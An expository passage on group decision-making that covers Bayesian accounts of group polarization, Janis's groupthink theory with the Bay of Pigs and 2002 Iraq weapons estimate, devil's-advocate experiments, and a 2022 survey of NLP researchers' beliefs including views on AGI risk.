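The result depends on where the jurors started. If they had started from 50 percent, an estimate of 25 percent would mean that each had found evidence in the manufacturer's favor, and pooling would lower their estimate to about 4 percent. Rational pooling therefore moves a group further from where its members started. Polarization experiments usually measure movement away from the middle of a scale instead. On a scale from 0 to 100, the jurors who rise from 25 to 75 would seem to have changed sides.

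### Any award can be rational

Sobel proves that if members' evidence need not be independent, then for essentially any finite set of recommendations and group decisions, some arrangement of evidence would make everyone involved rational. For example, suppose three people each look at one card, red or black, and must judge whether the number of red cards is odd. Each alone can only put the probability at 50 percent, but together they know the answer.

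If the model fits every outcome, a shift to the extreme does not show that a group reasoned badly, but it is also no evidence that the group reasoned as the model assumes. Some restrictions make the model easier to test. If signals are independent and stronger signals always call for higher awards, a jury whose members all propose more in one case than in another should also award at least as much in the first case.

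Sobel gives an example that fits damages awards. Each juror knows of a loss that the plaintiff certainly suffered, and the true harm may be larger, so only the largest known loss matters to the jury. Suppose six jurors know of losses of $100,000, $200,000 and so on up to $600,000. Under one choice of starting beliefs, each juror should propose one and a half times the loss she knows of. The proposals run from $150,000 to $900,000, with a median of $525,000. After pooling what they know, the jurors should award eight sevenths of the largest loss, or about $686,000.

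This jury rationally awards more than its median member proposed, as mock juries did. The award in this example can never exceed the highest proposal, so the example does not cover the cases in which mock juries awarded more than that. The award can even fall below every proposal. If all six jurors had separately learned of a $600,000 loss, each would propose $900,000, but together they should award $686,000.

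Mock jurors may also have little separate evidence, since experimenters give them all the same description of a case. Sobel (2006), in an earlier draft, *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, takes their different reactions as a sign that they interpret the description differently, and treats each interpretation as a private signal. This is reasonable if a juror's reading reflects something she knows, as with the former laboratory worker, but less convincing if she is merely in a harsher mood.

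### Why informed groups spread out

Roux and Sobel (2015), in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, give conditions under which the best decisions for groups vary more than the best decisions for individuals. They again assume that groups and individuals have the same preferences and that groups have better information. They consider only problems in which higher signals point to higher states of the world and call for higher actions.

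The heater lawsuit shows how this can happen. Suppose a juror notices something suspicious in 60 percent of cases where the manufacturer knew and 20 percent of cases where it did not. A juror who notices something puts the probability that the manufacturer knew at 25 percent, as before. One who notices nothing puts it at 5.3 percent, because noticing nothing is mild evidence that the manufacturer did not know. The table shows what happens over many lawsuits.

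| Jurors who noticed something | Share of lawsuits | Mean of separate estimates | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 18% | 33% |
| 1 | 37.4% | 12% | 7.7% |
| 0 | 46.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |

The pooled estimates range much more widely than the jurors' individual estimates, and the wider range is justified. The manufacturer knew in three quarters of the lawsuits in which all three jurors noticed something. Both kinds of estimate average 10 percent across all the lawsuits, which is how often manufacturers know.

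For numerical estimates, the general reason is an identity. If $\theta$ is the unknown quantity and $S$ the evidence, the best estimate in terms of squared error is $E[\theta \mid S]$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(E[\theta \mid S]) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta) - E[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid S)]$$

A group with more evidence has less uncertainty left, which makes the last term smaller and the variance of its estimates larger.

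Even when juries hear the same case, their awards can rationally vary more than individual jurors' proposals. Suppose the right award in cases of this kind averages $100,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and each juror's private evidence is unbiased but has a standard deviation of $30,000. If the right award in one case is $110,000, the typical juror will propose only $101,000, because her own evidence is weak, and jurors' proposals will have a standard deviation of $3,000. Juries of six that pool their evidence will typically award $104,000, with a standard deviation of $4,900. The awards vary more, but the typical error falls from about $9,500 to $7,700. So although the research on punitive damages found that awards varied more after deliberation, this does not prove that deliberation made them worse.

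The reasoning extends to the risky shift. Sobel's 2006 draft considers choices in which a fully informed person would go to one extreme. An investor who knew whether shares would beat bonds, for example, would buy only the better one. Suppose five partners start at 50 percent, and independent evidence brings each to 60 percent for shares. Their pooled estimate is 88 percent, so cautious partners who would each have bought a few shares should now buy many. If the evidence had favored bonds, pooling it would have produced a cautious shift.

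### Where the pooling breaks down

Sobel concedes that nobody who has sat on a committee will find perfect pooling realistic. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) studies a related model in which rational people see what the others do but not the evidence behind it. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size eventually learns more slowly this way than four people who share their signals. The title uses Janis's term in a different sense, since these people feel no pressure to agree. Jurors who go around the table announcing "25 percent" are in a similar position, because they hear one another's numbers without the reasons.

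People can also count the same evidence twice. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) models people who become overconfident and shift toward extremes because they combine one another's opinions without working out where those opinions came from. Suppose the three jurors correctly reach 75 percent and talk again the next day. If each treats the others' 75 percent as fresh evidence, the odds rise from 3:1 to 2,187:1, or more than 99.9 percent, even though no one has learned anything new.

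It can be rational for a group not to shift to the extreme when its members know one another's conclusions but cannot tell how far their evidence overlaps. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) responds to Sobel by considering a group that guards against the worst case of such overlap. This group always acts on a belief within the range that the separate signals support. Three jurors who know only that they all said 25 percent would therefore stay at 25 percent.

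### Foreseeing one's own change of mind

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks that models like these miss what is most puzzling about polarization. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, starts from a rule that binds every standard Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities only by taking in new evidence in the way the jurors did. If $P$ is her probability now and $P^*$ her probability later, then for any claim $q$

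$$P(q) = E[P^*(q)]$$

Her present opinion equals her best guess of her future one. Philosophers call this Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property.

A juror who has noticed something and whose estimate is 25 percent cannot expect the discussion to raise that estimate on average. She sees a 12 percent chance that both others noticed something too, which would raise her estimate to 75 percent, a 36 percent chance that only one did, which would raise it to 33 percent, and a 52 percent chance that neither did, which would lower it to 7.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, these estimates average exactly 25 percent. Only someone who already knows that all three jurors are at 25 percent, such as an experimenter who has read their forms, can predict the rise.

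People in like-minded groups, however, can often predict how their own opinions will shift. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Cohen had no opinion about a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language, which most Oxford students accepted and most Harvard students rejected. He could therefore predict how his opinion would move once he had chosen, although the choice was no evidence about the distinction.

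A skeptic could say that Cohen should not have been so sure of his future, so Dorst offers a tighter argument. Nathan has no political opinions yet. He gives a 50 percent probability to the claim that abortion is wrong and 50 percent to the claim that guns increase safety, and sees no connection between them. He therefore gives 50 percent to the claim that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who become politically engaged end up accepting both or rejecting both. If he sees at least a 40 percent chance of becoming 70 percent confident that both are true, and at least a 40 percent chance of becoming 70 percent confident that both are false, his expected future confidence that they are either both true or both false is at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, so he can foresee a rise from 50 percent without knowing which party he will join.

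Nathan might escape by treating the two claims as linked from the start, since whichever party is right about one may well be right about the other. Dorst answers with a more general proof. Write $A$ and $G$ for the two claims and $\mathrm{Cov}$ for the covariance Nathan sees between them, which measures how strongly he links them. Then

$$E[P^*(A \wedge G)] = E[\mathrm{Cov}^*(A,G)] + E[P^*(A)\,P^*(G)]$$

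Suppose he does not expect to link the claims less in future than he does now, and he expects his future opinions about them to rise or fall together. If Reflection holds for each claim separately, the right side must exceed $\mathrm{Cov}(A,G) + P(A)P(G)$, which is his present probability that both are true. So Reflection fails for at least one of the claims or for their conjunction, however strongly he links the claims at the outset.

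A reader objected that people choose their surroundings. College may make students more liberal, but liberals may also be more likely to go to college. This weakens the inference from student surveys, such as one in which 30.3 percent became more liberal and 16.8 percent more conservative. It weakens Nathan's case less, because his case depends only on what he can expect about himself.

Dorst grants that many Bayesian models produce polarization, among them the simulated groups of Pallavicini and colleagues (2018). Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, argue that when people who disagree see the same evidence, we should often expect even an unbiased Bayesian population to polarize. In all these models, though, people cannot predict which way their own opinions will move. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* adds that two Bayesians who disagree should each expect new evidence to narrow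 the gap between them on average. The theorem covers only evidence that both see, so it does not directly show that people in Colorado's two cities, who never heard each other's arguments, were irrational.

### Ambiguous evidence

Dorst does not conclude that predictable polarization is irrational, because he thinks Reflection rests on a faulty assumption, that a rational person can always be sure what it is rational to think. He calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure what it is rational to think. He proves that if people can expect an update to make them more accurate, it can violate Reflection only when the evidence is ambiguous.

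Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. Haley sees some letters with blanks between them and has seven seconds to judge whether they can be completed to form an English word. A fair coin toss determined whether they can. If there is a word, she finds it half the time, and then she is certain. If she finds nothing, the puzzle may be impossible or she may be missing something obvious. Dorst supposes that a string with a hidden word looks slightly more like a word than a string without one, and that Haley should respond to this difference even though she cannot be sure she is seeing it.

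| Outcome | How often | Standard Bayesian's confidence in a word | Confidence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, and she finds it | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Word, and she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| No word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

In Dorst's model, Haley can foresee that her confidence will rise from 50 to 58 percent on average. She should still welcome the puzzle, because her answer is never further from the truth than the standard Bayesian's and is sometimes closer. If she does many such puzzles, each about a different claim, she can predict that she will become confident that more than half of the claims are true, although she rightly expected about half at the start.

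Dorst argues that political evidence is lopsided in the same way. People find it easier to recognize flaws in arguments against their own view, and a persuasive speaker makes the evidence for one side easier to interpret than the evidence for the other. He reports an experiment with word puzzles that supports the polarizing effect, and simulations in which the mechanism reproduces group polarization. The simulations show that ambiguous evidence could move a like-minded group, but not that it moved the citizens of Boulder.

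Standard Bayesians reply that failing to find a word is itself the evidence, and that Haley should go to 33 percent whether or not a word was there. They can also call the comparison unfair, since Dorst lets Haley respond to a difference that the standard Bayesian cannot use. Dorst answers that this complaint assumes that anyone who can tell two situations apart at all can do so with certainty. Salow (2018), whom Dorst credits as an inspiration, accepts the link between ambiguity and foreseeable shifts but treats such shifts as a reason to deny that evidence can be ambiguous in this sense.

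Repeated puzzles also raise a difficulty for Dorst's account. If Haley kept a record of a hundred puzzles, she would find that her confidence averaged 58 percent but only about fifty had solutions. She would also find that a word was there every time she said 67 percent and never when she said 33 percent, so someone with that record could correct her answers. Dorst can reply that without a record, she may know her own confidence and still doubt that it is the rational one. His account therefore fits best where people seldom learn whether they were right, as in politics.

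### Telling the shifts apart

These arguments suggest checking whether the members held separate evidence, whether the shift made their judgments more accurate, and whether they could have foreseen it.

Experimenters can most easily check whether group members hold separate evidence when they hand it out themselves. Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2014), in *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups*, did this in an experiment on how group members respond to private signals and to information from one another. Hidden-profile experiments also control who knows what, as did Gigone and Hastie, whose groups made the opposite mistake by staying near the mean when they had good reason to go further. In Colorado, nobody recorded which arguments each citizen knew beforehand.

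To check accuracy, researchers need a right answer or a good substitute. Calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, is not enough. Dorst's Haley is not perfectly calibrated, unlike the standard Bayesian facing the same puzzles, but the average squared error of her probabilities is half as large. The football bets that Gabbay and colleagues studied come close to a check on accuracy, with the bookmakers' spread as the standard. Sobel admits in his 2006 draft that his model conflicts with Barber and Odean's finding that investment clubs take more risk than individual investors and earn lower returns. In contrast, groups in an experiment on estimating quantities, described below, moved apart and became more accurate.

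Checking whether a shift was foreseeable takes more care, because a group's belief can differ from what it does. Suppose overestimating the cost of a repair does three times as much harm as underestimating it. A sensible estimator will then give a figure below her best guess, and the less certain she is, the lower she will go. If she thinks the repair will cost $100, give or take $10, she should say about $93. A group with the same best guess but an uncertainty of only $4 should say about $97. This upward shift is predictable but still rational, because reflection restricts only the underlying beliefs.

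Schkade and colleagues' finding that juries award more than their median juror proposed does not show whether juries are rational. If awards are best guesses, then averaged over many cases, a jury's award should equal the mean of its members' proposals. A few very large proposals can pull that mean far above the median, so a jury can regularly award more than its median juror proposed without any foreseeable change in belief.

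Like-minded groups are less likely to pass this test. In the heater lawsuit, the agreement of three jurors was strong evidence because each thought disagreement more likely. Suppose instead that a recruiter interviews people until he finds three who noticed something suspicious. In a large enough pool he will find them whether or not the manufacturer knew, so their agreement reflects how he recruited. A juror who knows this should stay at about 25 percent unless the others' reasons are better than she expected. The Colorado researchers recruited in roughly this way, by excusing people who did not fit their city's reputation. A Boulder resident who already expected her neighbors to support a climate treaty learned little from the fact that they did.

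None of these experiments checked all three things in the same groups. Foreseeability would be the easiest to add, because it can be checked even on questions whose right answer will never be known. Before a meeting, an organizer could ask each member for her current estimate and the estimate she expects to give afterwards. A member who says 25 percent now and expects to say 40 after the meeting should be able to explain why she does not say 40 already.

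## Groupthink: the Bay of Pigs and the Iraq weapons estimate

Group polarization can happen among people who speak their minds freely, but Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist, thought that some of the worst decisions come from groups whose members keep their doubts to themselves. His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961, when about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro and lost to his forces within three days. In *Groupthink*, Janis quotes President Kennedy asking afterwards how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. The advisers were exceptionally able, so Janis looked for the cause in how they behaved as a group.

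### Janis's theory

Janis published his theory of groupthink as a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982. In groupthink, a close group's wish for agreement crowds out realistic judgment. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) presents the revised theory as a causal chain that starts with a cohesive group, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group works in isolation, its leader pushes a favorite option, it has no methodical procedure, and its members share a background and an ideology. Stress also raises the risk, whether it comes from an outside threat to which nobody sees a better answer than the leader's, or from failures, hard tasks and moral dilemmas that lower members' self-esteem.

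Members then seek agreement, and eight symptoms appear. The table gives Janis's own examples, all but one of them from the Bay of Pigs.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The advisers believed they could keep the American role secret, even after news of the plan had begun to leak |
| Explaining away warnings | (Vietnam) Officials expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to peace talks, and if it did not, four more weeks |
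| Belief in the group's morality | Senator Fulbright voiced his misgivings, and Kennedy went on to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Nobody questioned the assumption that Castro's air force and army were too weak to stop the landing |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once |
| Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, objected in a memorandum but hardly at all in meetings |
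| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defense had very different assumptions about the plan |
| "Mindguards" who keep out bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting, and Secretary of State Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

A group with these symptoms considers too few options and objectives. It does not re-examine the drawbacks of its preferred option or the merits of those it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, favors information that supports its choice, and makes no plans for setbacks.

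Janis thought that people under stress seek agreement to protect their self-esteem, and that they suppress their doubts without meaning to. He distinguished this from keeping quiet for fear of punishment. Schlesinger doesn't fit this description well, because he knew he was holding back and bitterly reproached himself afterwards. McCauley (1989), whose study Aldag and Fuller review, examined Janis's cases and found compliance, in which people agree in public but not in private, in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions.

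Janis compared the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy had largely the same advisers in both cases, but he had changed how they worked by the second, which ended in success. This comparison is better than studying a single failure, but the advisers had also learned from the earlier one, and the outcome of the missile crisis depended partly on Khrushchev's choices.

### What the archives added

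Janis relied on the memoirs and histories available to him around 1970. In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examines both decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and later memoirs. He reports that much of this evidence does not support Janis's account, and he thinks Janis overstated the role of group dynamics and understated that of politics.

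Kennedy had attacked the previous administration over Cuba in the 1960 campaign and then inherited its invasion plan. Canceling it would have left more than a thousand angry exiles free to tell reporters what they had trained for. He also insisted on a quieter landing to hide the American role, so the planners moved it from a site near the mountains to the Bay of Pigs.

Kennedy's briefings were also poor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success, and the general who led their review later said he had meant about three chances in ten. CIA planners assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the exiles could retreat to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas, although the new landing site was about 80 miles from the mountains, across swamps. In a 1961 report that stayed secret until 1998, the CIA's inspector general concluded that the agency should have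 warned Kennedy when success became doubtful.

A president with bad information and a political reason to go ahead could make this mistake without groupthink. But the explanations overlap, because an adviser who felt free to ask what "fair" meant and to check a map might have exposed both errors.

None of this shows that the group did worse than the average of its members would have done. Nobody collected their separate opinions beforehand, and when Kennedy asked his advisers to vote at the crucial meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger, whose doubts he knew about. There is better evidence that the group wasted information, because Rusk kept back officials' objections, including those of the head of his own department's intelligence bureau.

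### Cohesion and leadership in the laboratory

Researchers have tried to produce groupthink by making groups cohesive or giving them a domineering leader. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed eleven laboratory studies. In one of the earliest, Flowers (1977) had student teams play school administrators dealing with an aging teacher who could no longer control the class. Some teams were made up of acquaintances and others of strangers. Flowers trained the leaders either to welcome ideas or to press for their own solution, and gave each member some facts that the others lacked, as in a hidden profile. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the facts. Whether members knew one another made no difference.

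Leana (1985) asked student teams in what order a company should lay off six employees. Teams with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and accepted the leader's solution, although their members privately agreed with it less. Members of cohesive teams held back less than members of other teams, the opposite of what Janis predicted. According to Esser, Mullen and colleagues' meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Cohesion may harm decisions in large groups whose members are bound by liking rather than by commitment to the task.

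Cohesion can probably encourage dissent as well as suppress it, because people who feel secure in a group risk little by disagreeing. Janis knew that members who feel accepted are less likely to conform outwardly, but he thought their loyalty would keep them from having doubts.

Turner and colleagues (1992) came closest to recreating the situation Janis described. They warned some groups that instructors would show a videotape of them in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but similar groups did better when the researchers gave them an excuse for failing. That fits Janis's idea that members are protecting their self-esteem. However, groups with neither cohesion nor a threat also did badly, which his theory does not explain.

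The results on leadership are fairly consistent. Aldag and Fuller object that a leader who pushes one plan and cuts off discussion will, almost by definition, have a group that considers few alternatives. The objection has some force, but the finding still matters because Flowers's teams also failed to use facts that individual members held.

It is also unclear whether the eight symptoms are separate things. Richardson (1994) gave 284 people a commercial questionnaire with five questions on each symptom. Reliability, which is close to 1 when questions measure the same thing, was 0.70 for the whole questionnaire but between 0.02 and 0.46 for the individual symptoms. Esser reanalyzed the answers and found three underlying factors instead of eight.

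### Coding the historical cases

Other researchers have tried to test Janis's reading of history with methods less open to interpretation. Tetlock (1979) coded public statements by leaders in the cases Janis had used. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke about the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more than leaders in the other cases, but they did not criticize their opponents more.

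Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992) compared ten decisions in a study that Esser considers the most rigorous of its kind. They used Q-sort, in which coders rank a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. The coders worked from the standpoint of people who had written books and articles about each decision. The study then compared the resulting profiles with ideal profiles of groupthink and other ways of deciding, including careful or "vigilant" deciding.

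All seven of Janis's cases matched his classification, five as groupthink and two as vigilant. Janis had also suspected groupthink in three other decisions, but only the Chamberlain cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany matched the profile. The attempts to rescue the crew of the ship Mayaguez in 1975 and the American hostages in Iran in 1980 did not.

The researchers also estimated how strongly each part of Janis's causal chain led to the next. Structural and procedural faults, such as isolation and a biased leader, strongly predicted the search for agreement, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, and those predicted the defects in the decision. Cohesion and stressful circumstances added little or nothing. McCauley's coding suggests why, since all eight decisions he examined, including the successes, involved a cohesive group under threat.

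The agreement with Janis is impressive but not independent of him, because the source books were written by people who knew how each decision had turned out, some of whom may also have known his theory.

### Learning only from failures

Knowing that a decision failed can change how people see the process behind it. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment by Guzzo and colleagues (1986) in which people who learned that an outcome was bad inferred that the process had been bad too.

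Studying only failures can also make groupthink look like the cause when it isn't. Suppose that out of 100 government decisions, 60 show signs of groupthink and 30 of these fail, while 40 show no signs and 20 of these fail. A historian who studies only the 50 failures will find signs of groupthink in 60 percent of them and may take it for the cause, even though half the decisions failed with or without it. Detecting this requires studying successes too, and Janis studied only two. Combining his own and others' analyses, Esser lists ten decisions as well-documented cases of groupthink and five as vigilant. The vigilant decisions include the Iran hostage rescue, which ended with eight American servicemen dead. The groupthink cases include the quick first decision to respond with force in the missile crisis, which ended well.

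The term *groupthink* can also be used so loosely that it fits any group. Under what Aldag and Fuller call the weak interpretation, a few symptoms are enough, but confidence and pressure to agree occur in most committees, including successful ones. Janis (1989) rejected this reading and required nearly all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects. By that standard, Aldag and Fuller found no study that had fully tested the theory and none whose results all agreed with it. Fuller and Aldag (1998), in *Organizational Tonypandy*, later called the experience with groupthink an unfortunate episode in research on group problem solving, while Esser thought it was too early to judge.

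People still apply the word "groupthink" freely to failed companies and, more recently, to communities that estimate AI risk. In an article for the British Psychological Society, Aldag compares groupthink to the chupacabra, a legendary creature blamed for dead livestock in the Americas. He mentions the psychologists Reicher and Drury, who argued that blaming groupthink for mistakes over Covid obscured the real reasons for them.

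In *So Right It's Wrong*, Robert Baron (2005) tried to defend the theory by dropping most of its conditions. He accepted that groups suppress dissent and overestimate their own agreement, but argued that this requires neither a crisis nor intense cohesion, only that members identify with the group, see which view is the norm and doubt their own judgment. Baron's version fits the laboratory results much better, but it makes groupthink a weaker explanation of disasters, because if ordinary committees routinely behave this way, something else must distinguish the few whose decisions end in disaster.

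The evidence therefore supports parts of groupthink theory better than the whole. Groups consider less when their leaders announce a preference, careless procedures make this worse, and people do withhold doubts. But none of these effects requires a separate mechanism called groupthink. The theory's distinctive claim, that closeness itself produces bad decisions, has the weakest support.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

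A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint written judgment by American intelligence agencies. The October 2002 estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most of the major judgments in the estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons program. It said this "group think" led analysts, collectors and managers to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to ignore or minimize contrary evidence. The agencies had formal procedures for challenging assumptions but did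 not use them.

This differs from what Janis described. His groups were small and met face to face, while the presumption about Iraq spanned many agencies and several countries. The committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, called it "a global intelligence failure" (PBS, 2004). There was also open dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and the estimate printed its objection.

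Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia, reviewed the official American and British inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He argued that the analysts had reasoned plausibly from what they already believed. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had concealed a large nuclear program before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors ever since. The analysts could not easily see why a government with nothing to hide would behave like that. Jervis thought that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but not reversed it.

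Two analysts can handle the same evidence correctly and still reach very different conclusions if they start from different beliefs. To use invented numbers, suppose one analyst thinks it 80 percent likely that Iraq has active weapons programs, and then learns of a suspicious purchase that is twice as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89 percent. An analyst who started at 20 percent would reach only 33 percent.

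Searches that find nothing are also evidence. Suppose a search comes up empty 60 percent of the time if Iraq has hidden programs and 95 percent of the time if it has none. Three independent empty searches should then lower the analyst's estimate from 80 percent to about 50 percent. If she attributes each one to clever concealment and stays at 80, she is doing what the committee described. Jervis's defense therefore justifies the analysts' first guess better than their continued confidence. How much better depends on how independent the searches were, since one good hiding place could explain why all three found nothing.

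Analysts also had little good evidence to correct the presumption. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the United States had no human sources familiar with the suspected programs after UN inspectors left Iraq, and relied on defectors and foreign services. Several governments therefore shared some of the same reports, which made their agreement less informative than it looked. For example, an Iraqi defector in Germany known as Curveball fabricated much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories.

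Political pressure is a rival explanation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared earlier assessments with the October 2002 estimate and concluded that the shift between them "suggests, but does not prove", undue influence on the analysts. The timing is a problem for Jervis's explanation, because analysts had held much the same presumption about Iraq for years but had expressed it more cautiously. But some of the evidence, such as Curveball's story, was fairly recent.

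The estimate's errors, whatever their cause, may not have led to the war. A critic of Jervis notes in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole estimate at the time, and that the administration had begun its public campaign for war before the agencies wrote it.

Averaging the agencies' separate judgments on chemical and biological weapons would probably have given an equally wrong answer, because nearly all of them leaned the same way. So there is no sign that working together made the estimate worse than that average. A stronger criticism is that the agencies failed to use information they had, including some officials' doubts about Curveball, although those doubts are easier to pick out in hindsight.

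### Appointed and sincere dissenters

Janis recommended that at least one member play devil's advocate at every meeting on a policy choice. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this remedy with a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and exchanged arguments with three others, whose contributions the experimenters had written in advance. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two of the others also favored a low award. In some conditions the third argued for a high award, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases.

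Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their own initial position, while those who had faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides. A follow-up experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions groups came up with, and varied whether members knew the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any kind of devil's advocate.

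The arguments were identical in the first experiment, so the difference must come from how listeners saw the speaker. An appointed advocate would have argued against the majority whatever she thought, so her opposition is no sign that a thoughtful person has examined the case and disagreed. Listeners may also feel that hearing her out fulfills their duty to the other side.

These experiments measured how people thought, and a compensation award has no correct amount to check it against. Appointed advocates did improve decisions in one of the hidden-profile experiments, where one option was best. A leader who has collected private opinions before a meeting can ask a member who already disagrees to speak first, which is better than appointing someone at random.

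Even sincere dissenters may have little influence. Janis writes that President Johnson's advisers on Vietnam tolerated dissenters as long as they kept their doubts inside the group and did not challenge its basic assumptions. One dissenter was Bill Moyers, whom Johnson would greet at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

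## Pluralistic ignorance and the spiral of silence: a 2022 survey of language researchers

Arthur Schlesinger kept his objections to the Bay of Pigs plan out of the meetings, which left the other advisers with a false impression of how many people had doubts. Detecting such pluralistic ignorance requires asking each person what they think and what they expect the others to think, and nobody collected either answer from Kennedy's advisers.

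In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) collected both from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran their NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022, so their figures describe the field about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Two questions on every issue

Respondents to the survey rated 32 disputed statements, such as "the field focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models". They could agree, agree weakly, disagree weakly or disagree. They had no neutral option, but they could call a statement ill-posed or say they knew too little to judge it. After each group of statements, they predicted what share of their peers would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20 to 80–100 percent. To average the predictions, Michael and colleagues used the midpoint of each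 range.

Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. The published results cover only these 327, about 5 percent of the 6,323 people who met that criterion. Americans made up 58 percent of the 327 but only 35 percent of the association's members, and 73 percent of the 327 worked in academia. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

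The table shows some of the largest gaps, with one accurate prediction at the end for comparison.

| Statement, shortened | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should make more use of insights from fields such as cognitive science | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) | 65% | 88% |
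| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems of machine learning | 47% | 25% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| A model trained only on text could in some sense understand language | 49% | 51% |

Respondents also chose the most likely source of the next decade's most influential advances. The largest group, 33 percent, chose better formulation of problems and tasks, but only 12 percent of respondents had expected that answer to be the most popular.

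Some of these errors may reflect uncertainty. A respondent with no idea what colleagues thought would probably tick the middle range, which counts as 50 percent. If everyone had done so, the error would have been 33 points instead of 30 on scaling and 32 instead of 29 on cognitive science, so the predictions were hardly better than uninformed guesses. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a drift toward the middle could explain many of the gaps. But the predictions on scaling varied widely, so many people must have mistaken a minority view for a majority one. The respondents who felt completely sure of their predictions had the largest average error.

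A selection effect could also contribute, since the people who answered may differ from those who did not. On the scaling question, that difference would have to be very large. Only 17 percent of respondents agreed, so about 49 percent of nonrespondents would have to agree for the share across the whole field to reach 47 percent.

Michael and colleagues think public discussion of large models gave a misleading picture of what researchers believed. They worry that a young researcher may drop a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it, when most of them would agree with her.

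### General intelligence and catastrophe

Four of the statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI) and large-scale risk. AGI has no agreed definition, and the survey let each respondent decide what the term meant.

Of the survey's respondents, 58 percent agreed that understanding the possible development of AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57 percent regarded recent work on large-scale models as a significant step toward AGI. Among those who thought AGI an important concern, 74 percent also saw progress toward it, compared with 37 percent of those who did not. Of all respondents, 73 percent found it plausible that automation through AI could change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

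Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed with the fourth statement, that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly lead to a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women (46 percent) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53 percent). Nearly a quarter of all respondents both agreed with this statement and expected future NLP research to do more good than harm.

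The 36 percent cannot be turned into a p(doom), because respondents may have set different thresholds for "plausible", some as low as 1 percent and others above 5 percent. An all-out nuclear war also need not be an existential catastrophe. Some respondents complained that the comparison was too strong and said they would have accepted a milder statement, so Michael and colleagues infer that more than 36 percent were seriously concerned. Others objected to saying that AI systems make decisions at all, arguing that people choose the data, the design and the use.

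Researchers knew that their field was divided on the first two statements, which were about AGI itself, and their predictions split much as the answers did. The survey's evidence of pluralistic ignorance therefore comes mostly from arguments about method.

### Students who thought they were the only ones

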